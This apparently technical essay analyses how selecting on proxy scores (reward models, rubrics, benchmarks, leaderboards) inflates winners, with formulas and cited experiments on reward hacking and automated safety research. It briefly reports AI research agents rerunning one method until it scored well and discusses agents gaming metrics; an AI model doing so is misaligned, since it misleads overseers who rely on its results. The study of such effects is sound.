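Average accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192, as it was for three other reward models. The average can evidently rise even when more selection does harm on some problems. But the steep drop in the right-hand column is less informative than it looks, because with 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, the highest-scoring response is selected most of the time. Picking out problems whose accuracy falls at large n therefore mostly means picking those whose top-scoring response happens to be wrong. With a fresh pool of responses, accuracy on some of these problems would probably recover.

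Most experiments on programming agents use far fewer candidates. They usually compare the selected solution with a perfect choice, which succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one try solved 67.0% of tasks and the best of eight, as chosen by AI critics, solved 76.4%. A perfect choice would have solved 79.0%, so selection captured 78% of the possible gain. *SWE-Master* (2026), which used a model that simulates running the code, also reports results close to the perfect choice, but *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports a substantial gap with 32 candidates. None of the three papers reports a decline, but this is weak evidence that their proxies are safe under heavier selection, since the best of eight corresponds to d = 1.1 and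 the best of 32 to d = 1.6. On the invented curve above, the gold score would still be rising at both points.

An older experiment shows that the proxy's training data matter for programming agents too. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) reports that a single attempt solved 20.6% of tasks and that a perfect choice among eight attempts would have solved 37.8%. Selection with a proxy trained on both the agent's own attempts and other models' attempts reached 27%, while a proxy trained only on other models' attempts levelled off at around 22%. Most of the gain from selection therefore depended on including the agent's own attempts in the proxy's training data.

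With more candidates, we can see where a proxy stops distinguishing good candidates from bad ones. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a model wrote up to 500 programs per task, along with the tests for choosing among them. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the selected program was correct for 26.3% of tasks. The best possible use of the same test results would have given 34.0%, and about 43% of tasks had a correct program somewhere in the pool. No selection rule using these test results could close the gap between 34.0% and 43%, because the tests gave the same results for right and wrong programs. On BigCodeBench, that gap was 18.6 percentage points.

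The gold score can also start falling very early. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), judges picked the best of several attempts by an AI agent at each of 14 tasks. A random attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time, and the best judge raised this to 45.5% with ten attempts. A simpler agent judge and a method based on majority voting did best with five attempts and got worse with more. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, ended slightly below the random rate. With only 14 tasks, the exact turning points mean little, but success rates varied widely between judges choosing from the same attempts.

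Reinforcement learning against rubrics (written marking criteria) produces similar curves. In one run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the decline came much later with rubrics that researchers had refined repeatedly, using varied and excellent answers, than with the initial rubrics or ones refined with a single pair of answers. Better information about the top of the quality range delayed the turning point, even though most answers early in training are far below that level.

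The experiment closest to selection on a safety metric involves simulated robots. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, had a robot controller propose up to 75 short movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and for safety, such as avoiding contact with a person's hand. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator, such as misplacing objects by around 10 centimetres. A copy without these errors supplied the gold score.

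Over all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of attempts that were both successful and safe from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an error-free one. The gap was larger for safety alone, where the share of attempts with at least one violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and to 4.5% with the error-free one. In one group of tasks, safe success dropped from 82% to 70% between 30 and 75 candidates. But each of these two rates comes from 50 attempts, and Khattar and colleagues chose the group because it showed a strong effect, so the drop could be partly chance.

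Their most telling result comes from testing a rule that rejects every movement the simulator predicts to be unsafe. They applied it to saved decisions from 40 of the 60 tasks, in which the simulator had misplaced the objects. The rule picked a movement that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when there were five candidates, and in 161 when there were 75. A larger pool contains more movements that look safe and score well but break a constraint. No rule based on the simulator's predictions can filter these out, because the predictions show no violation.

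## Why the true score lags, levels off or falls

The measured curves decline because of errors in the proxies, and the shape of a curve depends on the kind of error. Random noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. If the proxy tracks quality among ordinary candidates but not among extreme ones, the gold score can fall. Occasional enormous errors can cancel the whole gain from selection. Gao and colleagues discuss their results using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), which divides Goodhart effects into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

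### Ordinary noise

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score P is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, where X and Z are both normally distributed with an average of zero. Now find the number k for which the remainder X − kP is uncorrelated with P:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X - kP,\, P) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - k\,[\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)] = 0$$

Because everything is normally distributed, an uncorrelated remainder is also independent of P, so it averages zero at every proxy score. What is left is kP, and therefore

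$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid P = p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; p$$

If the averages are not zero, the same factor applies to the candidate's lead over the average. When noise and gold score have equal variance, the factor is one half, so a candidate whose proxy score is 4 points above average has an expected gold score 2 points above average.

The formula holds at every proxy score, so the average winner's gold gain is the same fraction of its proxy gain at every n. Plotted against d, the two scores form nearly straight lines with different slopes. The gap between them keeps growing, but the gold score never falls. The fraction equals the squared correlation between the two scores, so even with a correlation of 0.9, noise accounts for 19% of the winner's proxy gain. Multiplying every proxy score by this fraction would remove the gap on average without changing which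 candidate wins.

The gold score can keep rising even if the noise is not normal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that independent noise cannot make the gold score fall if the logarithm of the noise's probability density never curves upwards. For any other smooth noise distribution, they show there are gold scores for which a higher proxy score sometimes indicates a worse candidate.

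Causal Goodhart looks much the same in these experiments. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting on a proxy that rewards length will then pick some answers that are long but uninformative, and the gold score will lag behind the proxy score.

### A relation that breaks at the extremes

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates unlike those on which the proxy was accurate. One example is the reward model that keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. With a small n, the winner is a thorough answer of normal length, but a larger pool may contain a rambling one that scores even higher. Gao and colleagues saw this problem in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

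This predicts that the true score will rise at first, then fall once selection regularly reaches the candidates for which the relation fails. It can fall below the score expected from a random pick, because the extreme candidates can be worse than average.

Gao and colleagues fit the gold score with the curve d(α − βd). The proxy score is roughly linear in d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, and its decline in larger proxies to greater robustness. This is plausible, but the fit does not test it, since other kinds of error can also bend a curve downwards. The formula must also eventually fail if the gold score has a lower limit, because it predicts that the score keeps falling without limit as d grows.

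An experiment by Gui and colleagues shows how easily a change in input can make a reward model unreliable. A language model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored them. When the reward model received both question and answer, the accuracy of the selected answers showed no statistically supported decline up to n = 256. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 6 percentage points. This decline largely disappeared when a fixed placeholder replaced the question, so the unfamiliar format may have contributed more to it than the missing question did.

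Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derive a similar rise and fall for a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes and only approximates what its designer wants. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is harmless and extreme optimization ends in catastrophe, but limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Making the objective itself safe would take an impractical amount of information about the designer's preferences.

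Best-of-n is much more limited than such an agent, because it can make a candidate at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If one candidate in a million is disastrous, the best of 100 will be disastrous at most 0.01% of the time, however bad the proxy is.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If gold scores and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a candidate with a proxy score of 20 is about 10⁴³ times as likely to have a gold score of 10 and an error of 10 as a gold score of 0 and an error of 20. A very high proxy score is then strong evidence of a very good candidate. If the error instead follows a power law, doubling its size might make it only eight times rarer, and the high proxy score is far more likely to come from an ordinary candidate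 with a huge error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove both halves of this contrast for errors that are independent of the gold score. They model selection as a cut-off on the proxy score and raise the cut-off without limit. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the gold score has no upper limit, the average gold score also grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the gold score has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average returns to that of the base distribution, so selection ends up no better or worse on average than a random pick.

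Exponential errors are the borderline case. Each extra point of error is equally improbable however large the error already is, so above some threshold a higher proxy score is no further evidence of a higher gold score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the gold score then levels off. For example, if gold scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors have the same standard deviation, the average gold score levels off at 0.74. With normal errors it would approach 1, and with power-law errors it would eventually fall back to 0.5.

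The peak can come early. Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for answers that are right half the time, using errors from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. The best n was 5, 11 or about 23 draws, depending on how heavy the tails were, and tripling the size of the errors barely changed it. In separate simulations with heavy-tailed errors, the gold score declined within 512 draws even when its overall correlation with the proxy score was 0.95. With only slightly heavy tails, the gold score was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

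### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that Starling would rate unusually highly. If a model produced the best string they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. That is more divergence than best-of-n produces with a million draws.

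These tests measured the tails of the proxy score because the researchers had no gold score to calculate the errors from. Light-tailed scores are reassuring if the errors are independent of quality. But if the errors were independent and light-tailed, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured should not have occurred. Kwa and colleagues recognise this conflict and suspect that errors and quality are related in practice.

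Such a relation can lower the gold score even without heavy-tailed errors. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common. Good answers have a gold score of 1 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, while bad answers have a gold score of 0 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. At a proxy score of 1, an answer is about twice as likely to be good as bad. At a proxy score of 6, it is about 1,500 times as likely to be bad as good, because a good answer would need an error of five standard deviations to score that high, while a bad one would need only three.

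Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normally distributed, extreme selection ends up picking the candidates with the noisiest scores, whatever their quality. In one of their simulations, the gold score fell by 1.94 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of a random pick. Lighter-tailed errors do not necessarily help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example in which large errors occur mainly on bad candidates, so a lighter tail makes the gold score fall faster.

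Later evidence suggests that the problem is uncommon but real. Gui and colleagues examined 13 trained reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved programming. One reward model did best at n = 2. Three others did best with no selection, and selecting with them at n = 32 lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points. One of the three was a Starling 7B model, apparently the one whose scores had looked light-tailed.

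The spread of the top scores predicted no better than chance where a limit on n would help. The correctness of the top-scoring responses predicted this well, as did the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking responses. The shape of the score distribution is therefore weak evidence about the effect of selection.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that public reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also trained a small language model to find any token string, even nonsense, that a reward model would rate highly. With a standard KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. A proxy can look light-tailed on ordinary samples and still give extreme scores to candidates optimized against it. The tail may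 also differ between prompts, as Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) assume in *Best-of-Tails*.

### The same start can lead to different ends

The table shows the winner's average gold score under three invented proxies. Gold scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every proxy has independent normal noise of the same size. The "noise only" proxy has no other fault. With the "relation breaks" proxy, the top 1 in 100,000 candidates by proxy score are overlong answers with an average gold score of −1. The "heavy-tailed errors" proxy adds a power-law error of at least 100 points to one score in 100,000, regardless of quality.

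| n | Noise only | Relation breaks | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.25 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.46 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to n = 100, the curves are identical to two decimal places. At n = 1,000 they differ by at most 0.04, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than a thousand repetitions of the search. Both faulty proxies still give better results at 10,000 draws than at 1,000. By a million draws, one has lost all the gain from selection and the other yields candidates far worse than average.

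A curve fitted to the first few rows therefore cannot be used to predict how it will continue. Gui and colleagues prove this in general. If a fault affects only the top fraction δ of candidates, it changes the winner's average gold score by at most nδ times the range of possible gold scores, so it is practically invisible until n approaches 1/δ. For any curve measured up to some n, there is another that is almost identical up to that point and later returns to the level of a random pick. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates in the pool.

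Gao and colleagues successfully extrapolated from 1,000 draws to 60,000, which shows that their proxies had no large hidden fault in that range. Another proxy could still have one. A research programme that tries 150 methods has even less evidence to rely on, since independent draws would give it only a 14% chance of trying one from the top thousandth.

### Deliberate manipulation

In adversarial Goodhart, whatever produces the candidates actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their data, because their models were not capable enough. They thought later systems might be, and warned that their fitted curves might then no longer hold.

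The faulty proxies in the table work well for thousands of draws because only one candidate in 100,000 exploits the fault or benefits from it by accident. If an agent that games metrics could produce such candidates half the time, 75% of best-of-two searches would include at least one.

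## From text samples to experiments: making a forecast

A forecast for a research programme needs the same inputs as an experiment on text: candidates, a base distribution, a proxy score, a gold score and the number of candidates, n. Each of these is harder to specify in research.

### From responses to methods

In research, a candidate can be a training method, a single training run, or just a new random seed, the number that fixes chance events such as the order of the training data. If a run goes unusually well by luck and a company releases the resulting model, the luck causes no error, because that model really is better. But the luck won't carry over if the company applies the same method to a larger model. Chen and colleagues averaged out some of the luck by training models with three seeds for each idea from human researchers, but their agents submitted only one model per try.

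The base distribution is the range of methods the team would try if it saw no scores. Researchers can't keep sampling from it as they can from a language model, because the team can't forget the results it has seen. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the closest thing to unselected draws is a set of 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who couldn't revise them after seeing scores. The average of the base distribution is also the zero point of the forecast. If the average method improves on the untrained model by 20 points and the winner by 36, only the winner's 16-point lead over the average comes from selection and needs a discount.

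Research differs most from the text experiments in its proxy. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so the gaps that Gao and colleagues measured come entirely from mismatch. A safety benchmark has mismatch too, but its score also depends on which items it includes. A forecast based only on the text curves would leave out this sampling error.

Combining several benchmarks complicates the error further. Chen and colleagues ranked methods by the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks, where each score was the share of the possible improvement the method achieved. If a method achieves 60% on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, one point gained by luck on the weak benchmark raises the mean by 1.6 points, while one gained on a strong benchmark raises it by only 0.15. So luck on a method's weakest benchmark can determine whether it ranks first.

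The count n should include every candidate whose score could have made it the winner. In one experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers), three teams of agents proposed 1,188 methods and scored 453, of which 405 passed the checks on general capability and needless refusals. Only those 405, an average of 135 per team, could have won. Proposals that nobody scored don't count because they add no selection on the proxy, but scores that a team saw and discarded do, even if its paper leaves them out.

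Nobody can measure in advance how a model will behave in real use, so any substitute for the gold score is another proxy. For example, Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### The expected shortfall from sampling error

The sampling error is the easier part to forecast. Take a benchmark with 200 items, about the average in the study by Chen and colleagues, and methods that pass roughly half of them. The standard error of one score is

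$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. Assume that the methods' true scores, meaning their scores on endless items of the same kind, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent of the true scores, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 3.5²) = 6.1 points.

The next step is to find how far the highest of n such scores lies above the average. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for this distance in standard deviations, which works for n up to 100 million:

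$$\left(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942\right)^4$$

The best of 150 methods should score 2.65 standard deviations above average. One standard deviation of the measured scores is 6.1 points, so the winner should look 2.65 × 6.1 = 16.2 points better than average. With normal noise, the fraction of this lead that is real is the true variance divided by the total variance, here 25/37.5, or two thirds.

| Methods tried | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by | Shortfall |
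|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 16.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.8 | 19.9 | 9.9 |

All figures are in percentage points and compare the winner with the average method. Going from 150 methods to a million nearly doubles the shortfall. Selection is still worthwhile in every row, since the largest search does find the best method. The last row assumes that the bell curve holds out to one method in a million, which no research programme could check.

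These figures are averages over many searches, and a single search can differ. With 150 methods, the shortfall averages 5.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. In about one search in 28, the winner is better than its score.

The forecast depends heavily on how much the methods' true scores vary. If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the top-scoring method of 150 would look 10.7 points better than average but be only 2.6 points better. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would look 28 points better and be 25 points better. Smith and Winkler described the same effect in their work on the optimizer's curse, and their 2007 *Correction* gives new figures for a choice among three options. When the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors, as first reported. When the true values lie one standard error apart, it is 0.54,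 where the original paper gave 0.22. It becomes negligible, at 0.07, only when the values are three standard errors apart.

### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The analyst combines each estimate with a prior, which describes how good the options were likely to be before anyone measured them. In the example above, this means multiplying every method's lead by two thirds. A reader commenting on the web page *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that it is often unclear what prior to use. A research programme with 150 scored methods can reasonably estimate the prior from the scores themselves. In this example, the scores have a variance of 37.5, and subtracting the known sampling variance of 12.5 leaves 25 for real differences between methods. With 150 unrelated methods, chance would typically move the estimate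 of 25 by about 4 in either direction.

When some scores are noisier than others, the correction can change which method ranks first. Another comment on that page illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is almost exact. The other nine can be off by up to about 20 coins, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice. Similarly, a method with a slightly lower score on 2,000 items can be a better choice than one with the top score on only 200.

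The bell curve is an assumption, and the evidence for it comes from text. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing against a reward model resembles choosing among independent draws from a bell curve using noisy feedback. The scores of training methods can be distributed quite differently. Under the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used, a method that fails to improve on even one benchmark scores zero, so many methods may score zero while a few do well. If the real differences between methods have a long upper tail, we should discount the leading method less than the figure of two thirds implies.

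### A guarantee for any distribution

A team may want a limit on the error that doesn't depend on a bell curve. For one method chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives such a limit. If a benchmark has m independent items, each scored between 0 and 1, the probability that the method's score is off by more than ε is at most

$$2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

With n methods, the probability that at least one score is off by that much is at most n times as large. Setting this to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

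$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every score, including the winner's, is within ε of its true value. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies this bound to AI agents that do machine-learning research. The table gives ε in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

| Methods | 200 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
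| 1 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| 150 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.9 | 4.2 |

The guarantee is much wider than the expected shortfall because it has to cover unlucky searches and every possible distribution of scores. With 150 methods and 200 items, it allows an error of 14.7 points, while the average inflation under the bell-curve forecast is 5.4 points. The guarantee also holds however strongly the methods' errors are correlated, because adding up the probabilities doesn't require independence. For pass/fail items, Bertran and colleagues use a sharper version that can be about half as wide when accuracy is far from 50%.

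Under this bound, the number of items needed depends much more on the desired precision than on the number of methods tried. Going from 150 methods to a million requires only twice as many items for the same ε, but halving ε requires four times as many. Chen and colleagues accepted benchmarks with as few as 25 independently scored items. With 25 items and 150 methods, ε would be 42 points, which is too wide to be useful. However, if a template turned one scenario into many prompts, they counted it as one item, which is right because near-identical prompts don't provide independent evidence.

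The bound holds only if the n methods are fixed before anyone sees a score. If earlier scores influence later tries, n must instead count every method the search could have reached, which can be far larger. The bound also doesn't account for mismatch, because it only compares a measured score with the score expected on unlimited items of the same kind.

### Shared test items and near-copies

The forecast of 16 and 11 points assumes that each method's error is independent, but methods are normally tested on the same items. If those items happen to be easy, every score rises and the ranking stays the same. Only the part of the error that differs between methods can affect which one scores highest. If half of the error variance is common to all methods, the best of 150 appears 14.8 points better than average but is actually 11.8 points better, so the shortfall drops from 5.4 points to 3.0. The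 common part still makes all the scores too high or too low together, typically by 2.5 points, but selection doesn't increase this error.

Near-copies are a bigger complication. Suppose the 150 methods form ten families of 15, and all the methods in a family are equally good. The result depends on whether the copies also share their errors. If they give the same answers to the same items, the search is effectively a best-of-ten. If each copy has its own error, the best family has 15 chances at a lucky score.

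| 150 tries consisting of | Winner looks better by | Winner is better by | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 unrelated methods | 16.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Ten families, separate errors | 14.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Ten families, identical errors | 9.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| One method, separate errors | 9.4 | 0 | 9.4 |

The effective n is the number of independent tries that would give the same result as the actual search. The table shows why a single effective n isn't enough. With ten families and separate errors, the winner is about as good as the best of 16 independent methods, but its score is about what we'd expect from the best of 65. Someone who treated all 150 tries as independent and kept two thirds of the winner's lead would expect a real lead of 9.6 points, but the average is 7.2. Replacing 150 with a smaller n in the KL formula doesn't fix this. Exact repeats lower the KL divergence, as Beirami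 and colleagues proved, but near-copies with separate errors still produce extra lucky scores.

A better approach is to average the scores within each family and choose the family with the highest average. The winning family would appear 7.8 points better than average and actually be 7.6 points better. This finds slightly better methods than picking the highest single score, and it removes nearly all of the inflation. It requires knowing which methods belong to the same family.

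Automated searches probably contain many near-copies. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each kind of misbehaviour into families taken from the research literature. Among the methods for reducing sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In repeated searches for ways to resist jailbreaks, the diversity of recent methods fell to about 0.4 bits in the second half, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common families out of the eight available. The effective n is surely higher than 1.3, because methods in one family can differ a lot in their details and results. Comparing the methods' answers item by item would give better evidence, because it directly measures how far their errors overlap.

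The last row of the table corresponds to running one method repeatedly until it gets a good score. Chen and colleagues caught their agents doing this in 26 cases. On a fixed set of items, runs differ only because of randomness in training and answering, so the gain would be smaller than 9.4 points and due entirely to luck.

### Choosing among whole models

Selection among finished models has already caused a public dispute. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that companies could test several unreleased variants there and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its release of Llama 4.

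To measure the effect of luck, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a rough calculation supports this. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 rating points. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an average difference of 1.13 standard errors between two draws, or about 12 points here, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable, though still enough to matter on a crowded leaderboard. Publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 22.

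Singh and colleagues' simulation of larger searches drew sharper criticism. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing twenty, which cannot both be right under the same assumptions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply, objects that the simulation mixes real differences between variants with random error, and that the size of the gain depends on a variance the researchers chose. It also argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the inflation from luck alone at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, the same search with 1,000 votes would give about 19 points.

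LMArena is right that only the random part makes a rating misleading as an estimate of what voters prefer. But Singh and colleagues have a point about fairness, because a company with 27 tries can overtake a company with better models and only one try, even if every rating is accurate.

The random part is easy to correct with new data. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena (2025) marks the rating of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Those votes played no part in the selection, so they give an unbiased estimate of the winner's rating. A safety team can do the same by testing its winning method on fresh items. But new voters have much the same tastes as the old ones, so a variant that won because voters like confident, well-formatted answers will keep its high rating even if its answers are no more accurate.

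### Forecasting mismatch

The earlier example of 150 independent methods with a true standard deviation of 5 points can also show how mismatch adds to the shortfall. We now assume that 64% of the true variance reflects the property people want and the rest is mismatch, also normal and independent. These shares are invented. The table divides the winner's lead into its parts, in percentage points, for a small and a large benchmark.

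| | 200 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Winner looks better by | 16.2 | 13.4 |
| Part due to sampling error | 5.4 | 0.3 |
| Part due to mismatch | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Lead in the wanted property | 6.9 | 8.4 |

More items nearly eliminate the sampling error and help the team find a better method. But the part due to mismatch grows from 3.9 to 4.7 points, because the search now selects more precisely on what the benchmark measures, including its flaws. If the benchmark stops tracking the property among top-scoring methods, the winner can be much worse than the figures in the table.

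The gold curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, d(α − βd), allows for this. Its constants depend on the proxy, so researchers can't reuse values from reward models for a safety benchmark. To fit new ones, they would need to score methods on a second, independent measure at two or more levels of selection. The best of 6 methods lies at about d = 1 and the best of 150 at about d = 2. If the curve were a straight line, the gain on the second measure would be twice as large at d = 2 as at d = 1, and β is half of any shortfall from that. For instance, gains of 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations would give β = (1.6 − 1.2)/2 = 0.2 and α = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

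Chen and colleagues ran a small version of this design. For two kinds of misbehaviour, they audited methods at four ranks of the leaderboard, from near the bottom to the top, with 100 audits each. This can show whether the audit score follows the benchmark score at all, but it samples the top of the ranking too sparsely to fit β. In a best-of-ten search, 65% of winners come from the top tenth of the base distribution, so most of the audits should be in that tenth.

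Even auditing every method in one search wouldn't be enough, because the estimate at n = 150 would rest on a single winner, whose gold score could easily be most of a standard deviation from the average winner's. To distinguish a β of 0.2 from zero, researchers would need to estimate both average gains to within about 0.09 standard deviations. If the correlation between the two measures is between 0.6 and 0.8, that would take roughly 60 to 90 complete searches.

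Running ninety searches would be impractical for human teams, but automated agents make it affordable. Chen and colleagues ran five agents for up to 48 hours per search at about $4 per agent-hour, or at most $960 in model usage. Ninety searches would therefore cost about $86,000, plus computing time for training and audits. The team had already run 21 searches on jailbreaks to test whether human ideas help the agents.

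The harder requirement is that the second measure not share the first one's flaws. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues set aside one benchmark that the agents never saw, but these benchmarks differ in how independent they are of the ones the agents optimized. For prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack a model, the agents optimized scores on text prompts, and the held-out benchmark tested a model that uses tools. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark consisted of other games from a collection that the agents were already optimizing. If that collection mislabels some harmless moves as power seeking, or misses some harmful ones, a method can improve scores on both sets of games without making the model any safer. The fitted β would then be close to zero however large the mismatch between scores and safety was.

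## When each try learns from the last, or aims at the metric

The forecast for 150 methods treated them as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a research team builds on what worked, and an AI agent may know exactly which benchmark will be used to evaluate its work. In these cases, the number of tries no longer determines the selection pressure. 1,000 tries can produce anywhere from about 4 to 45 nats, depending on how a team arranges them.

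### Selection in rounds

Suppose a training method has ten parts, such as the source of the data, its format and the learning rate, and a team settles them one at a time. It tries 100 versions of the first part, keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and moves on to the second. Let xᵢ be the version it keeps in round i, q the distribution of its choices, and p the distribution if it picked at random from the same versions. The probability of a whole sequence of choices is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the KL divergence adds up over the rounds. This is the chain rule:

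$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \,\|\, p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\big)\Big]$$

Each term is at most 3.6 nats, the value for best-of-100, so ten rounds allow up to 36 nats. If the team instead drew 1,000 complete methods and kept the best, it would get only 5.9 nats. It would need about 10¹⁶ draws to reach 36 in a single selection. With ten rounds, the team can reach 36 nats because it chooses among 100¹⁰ combinations while testing only 1,000 of them.

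Beirami and colleagues prove the same bound for a language model that writes in blocks, picking the best of n candidates for each block before writing the next. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to blocks of 16 tokens (words or parts of words). For a typical response, the bound is 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with 16. Picking the best of n complete responses would take about 3 trillion draws to give a bound of 27.7 nats, whereas the blockwise method writes only about 240 blocks.

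The pressure can be higher still if a generator learns to imitate the winners and the next round draws from it. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains language models this way. Best-of-100 from a best-of-100 distribution equals best-of-10,000 from the original, because the winner's quantile is below u with probability u¹⁰⁰ after one round and (u¹⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰ after two. Ten rounds equal best-of-10²⁰, or 45 nats. Even with best-of-two, the mildest selection, twenty rounds equal about one round of best-of-a-million.

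| How a team uses 1,000 tries | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fresh pools of 100, using only the last winner | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| One pool of 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Ten rounds of 100, each settling one part | up to 36 | up to 6.0 |
| Ten rounds of 100, each drawing from a perfect imitation of the last winners | 45 | 6.7 |

The last row leaves out the many extra samples a generator needs to learn the winners' distribution. A research team usually has one winner to build on, so the third row is the better comparison. Even the third row is an upper limit, because later changes can undo earlier selection. If the team replaces its training data in round seven, for example, its earlier choice of data no longer counts.

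The formula for independent draws gave 4.0 nats for the about 150 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues. Thirty rounds of five would allow up to 24 nats, the maximum for any division into equal rounds.

More selection pressure also produces more real progress. If the ten parts contribute equally and independently to a normally distributed proxy score, the method chosen over ten rounds scores 7.9 standard deviations above average, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000 complete methods. If half the variance in each part is noise, half of each method's lead over the average is real. The stepwise search then finds a much better method, but the score overstates that method's quality by 4.0 standard deviations instead of 1.6.

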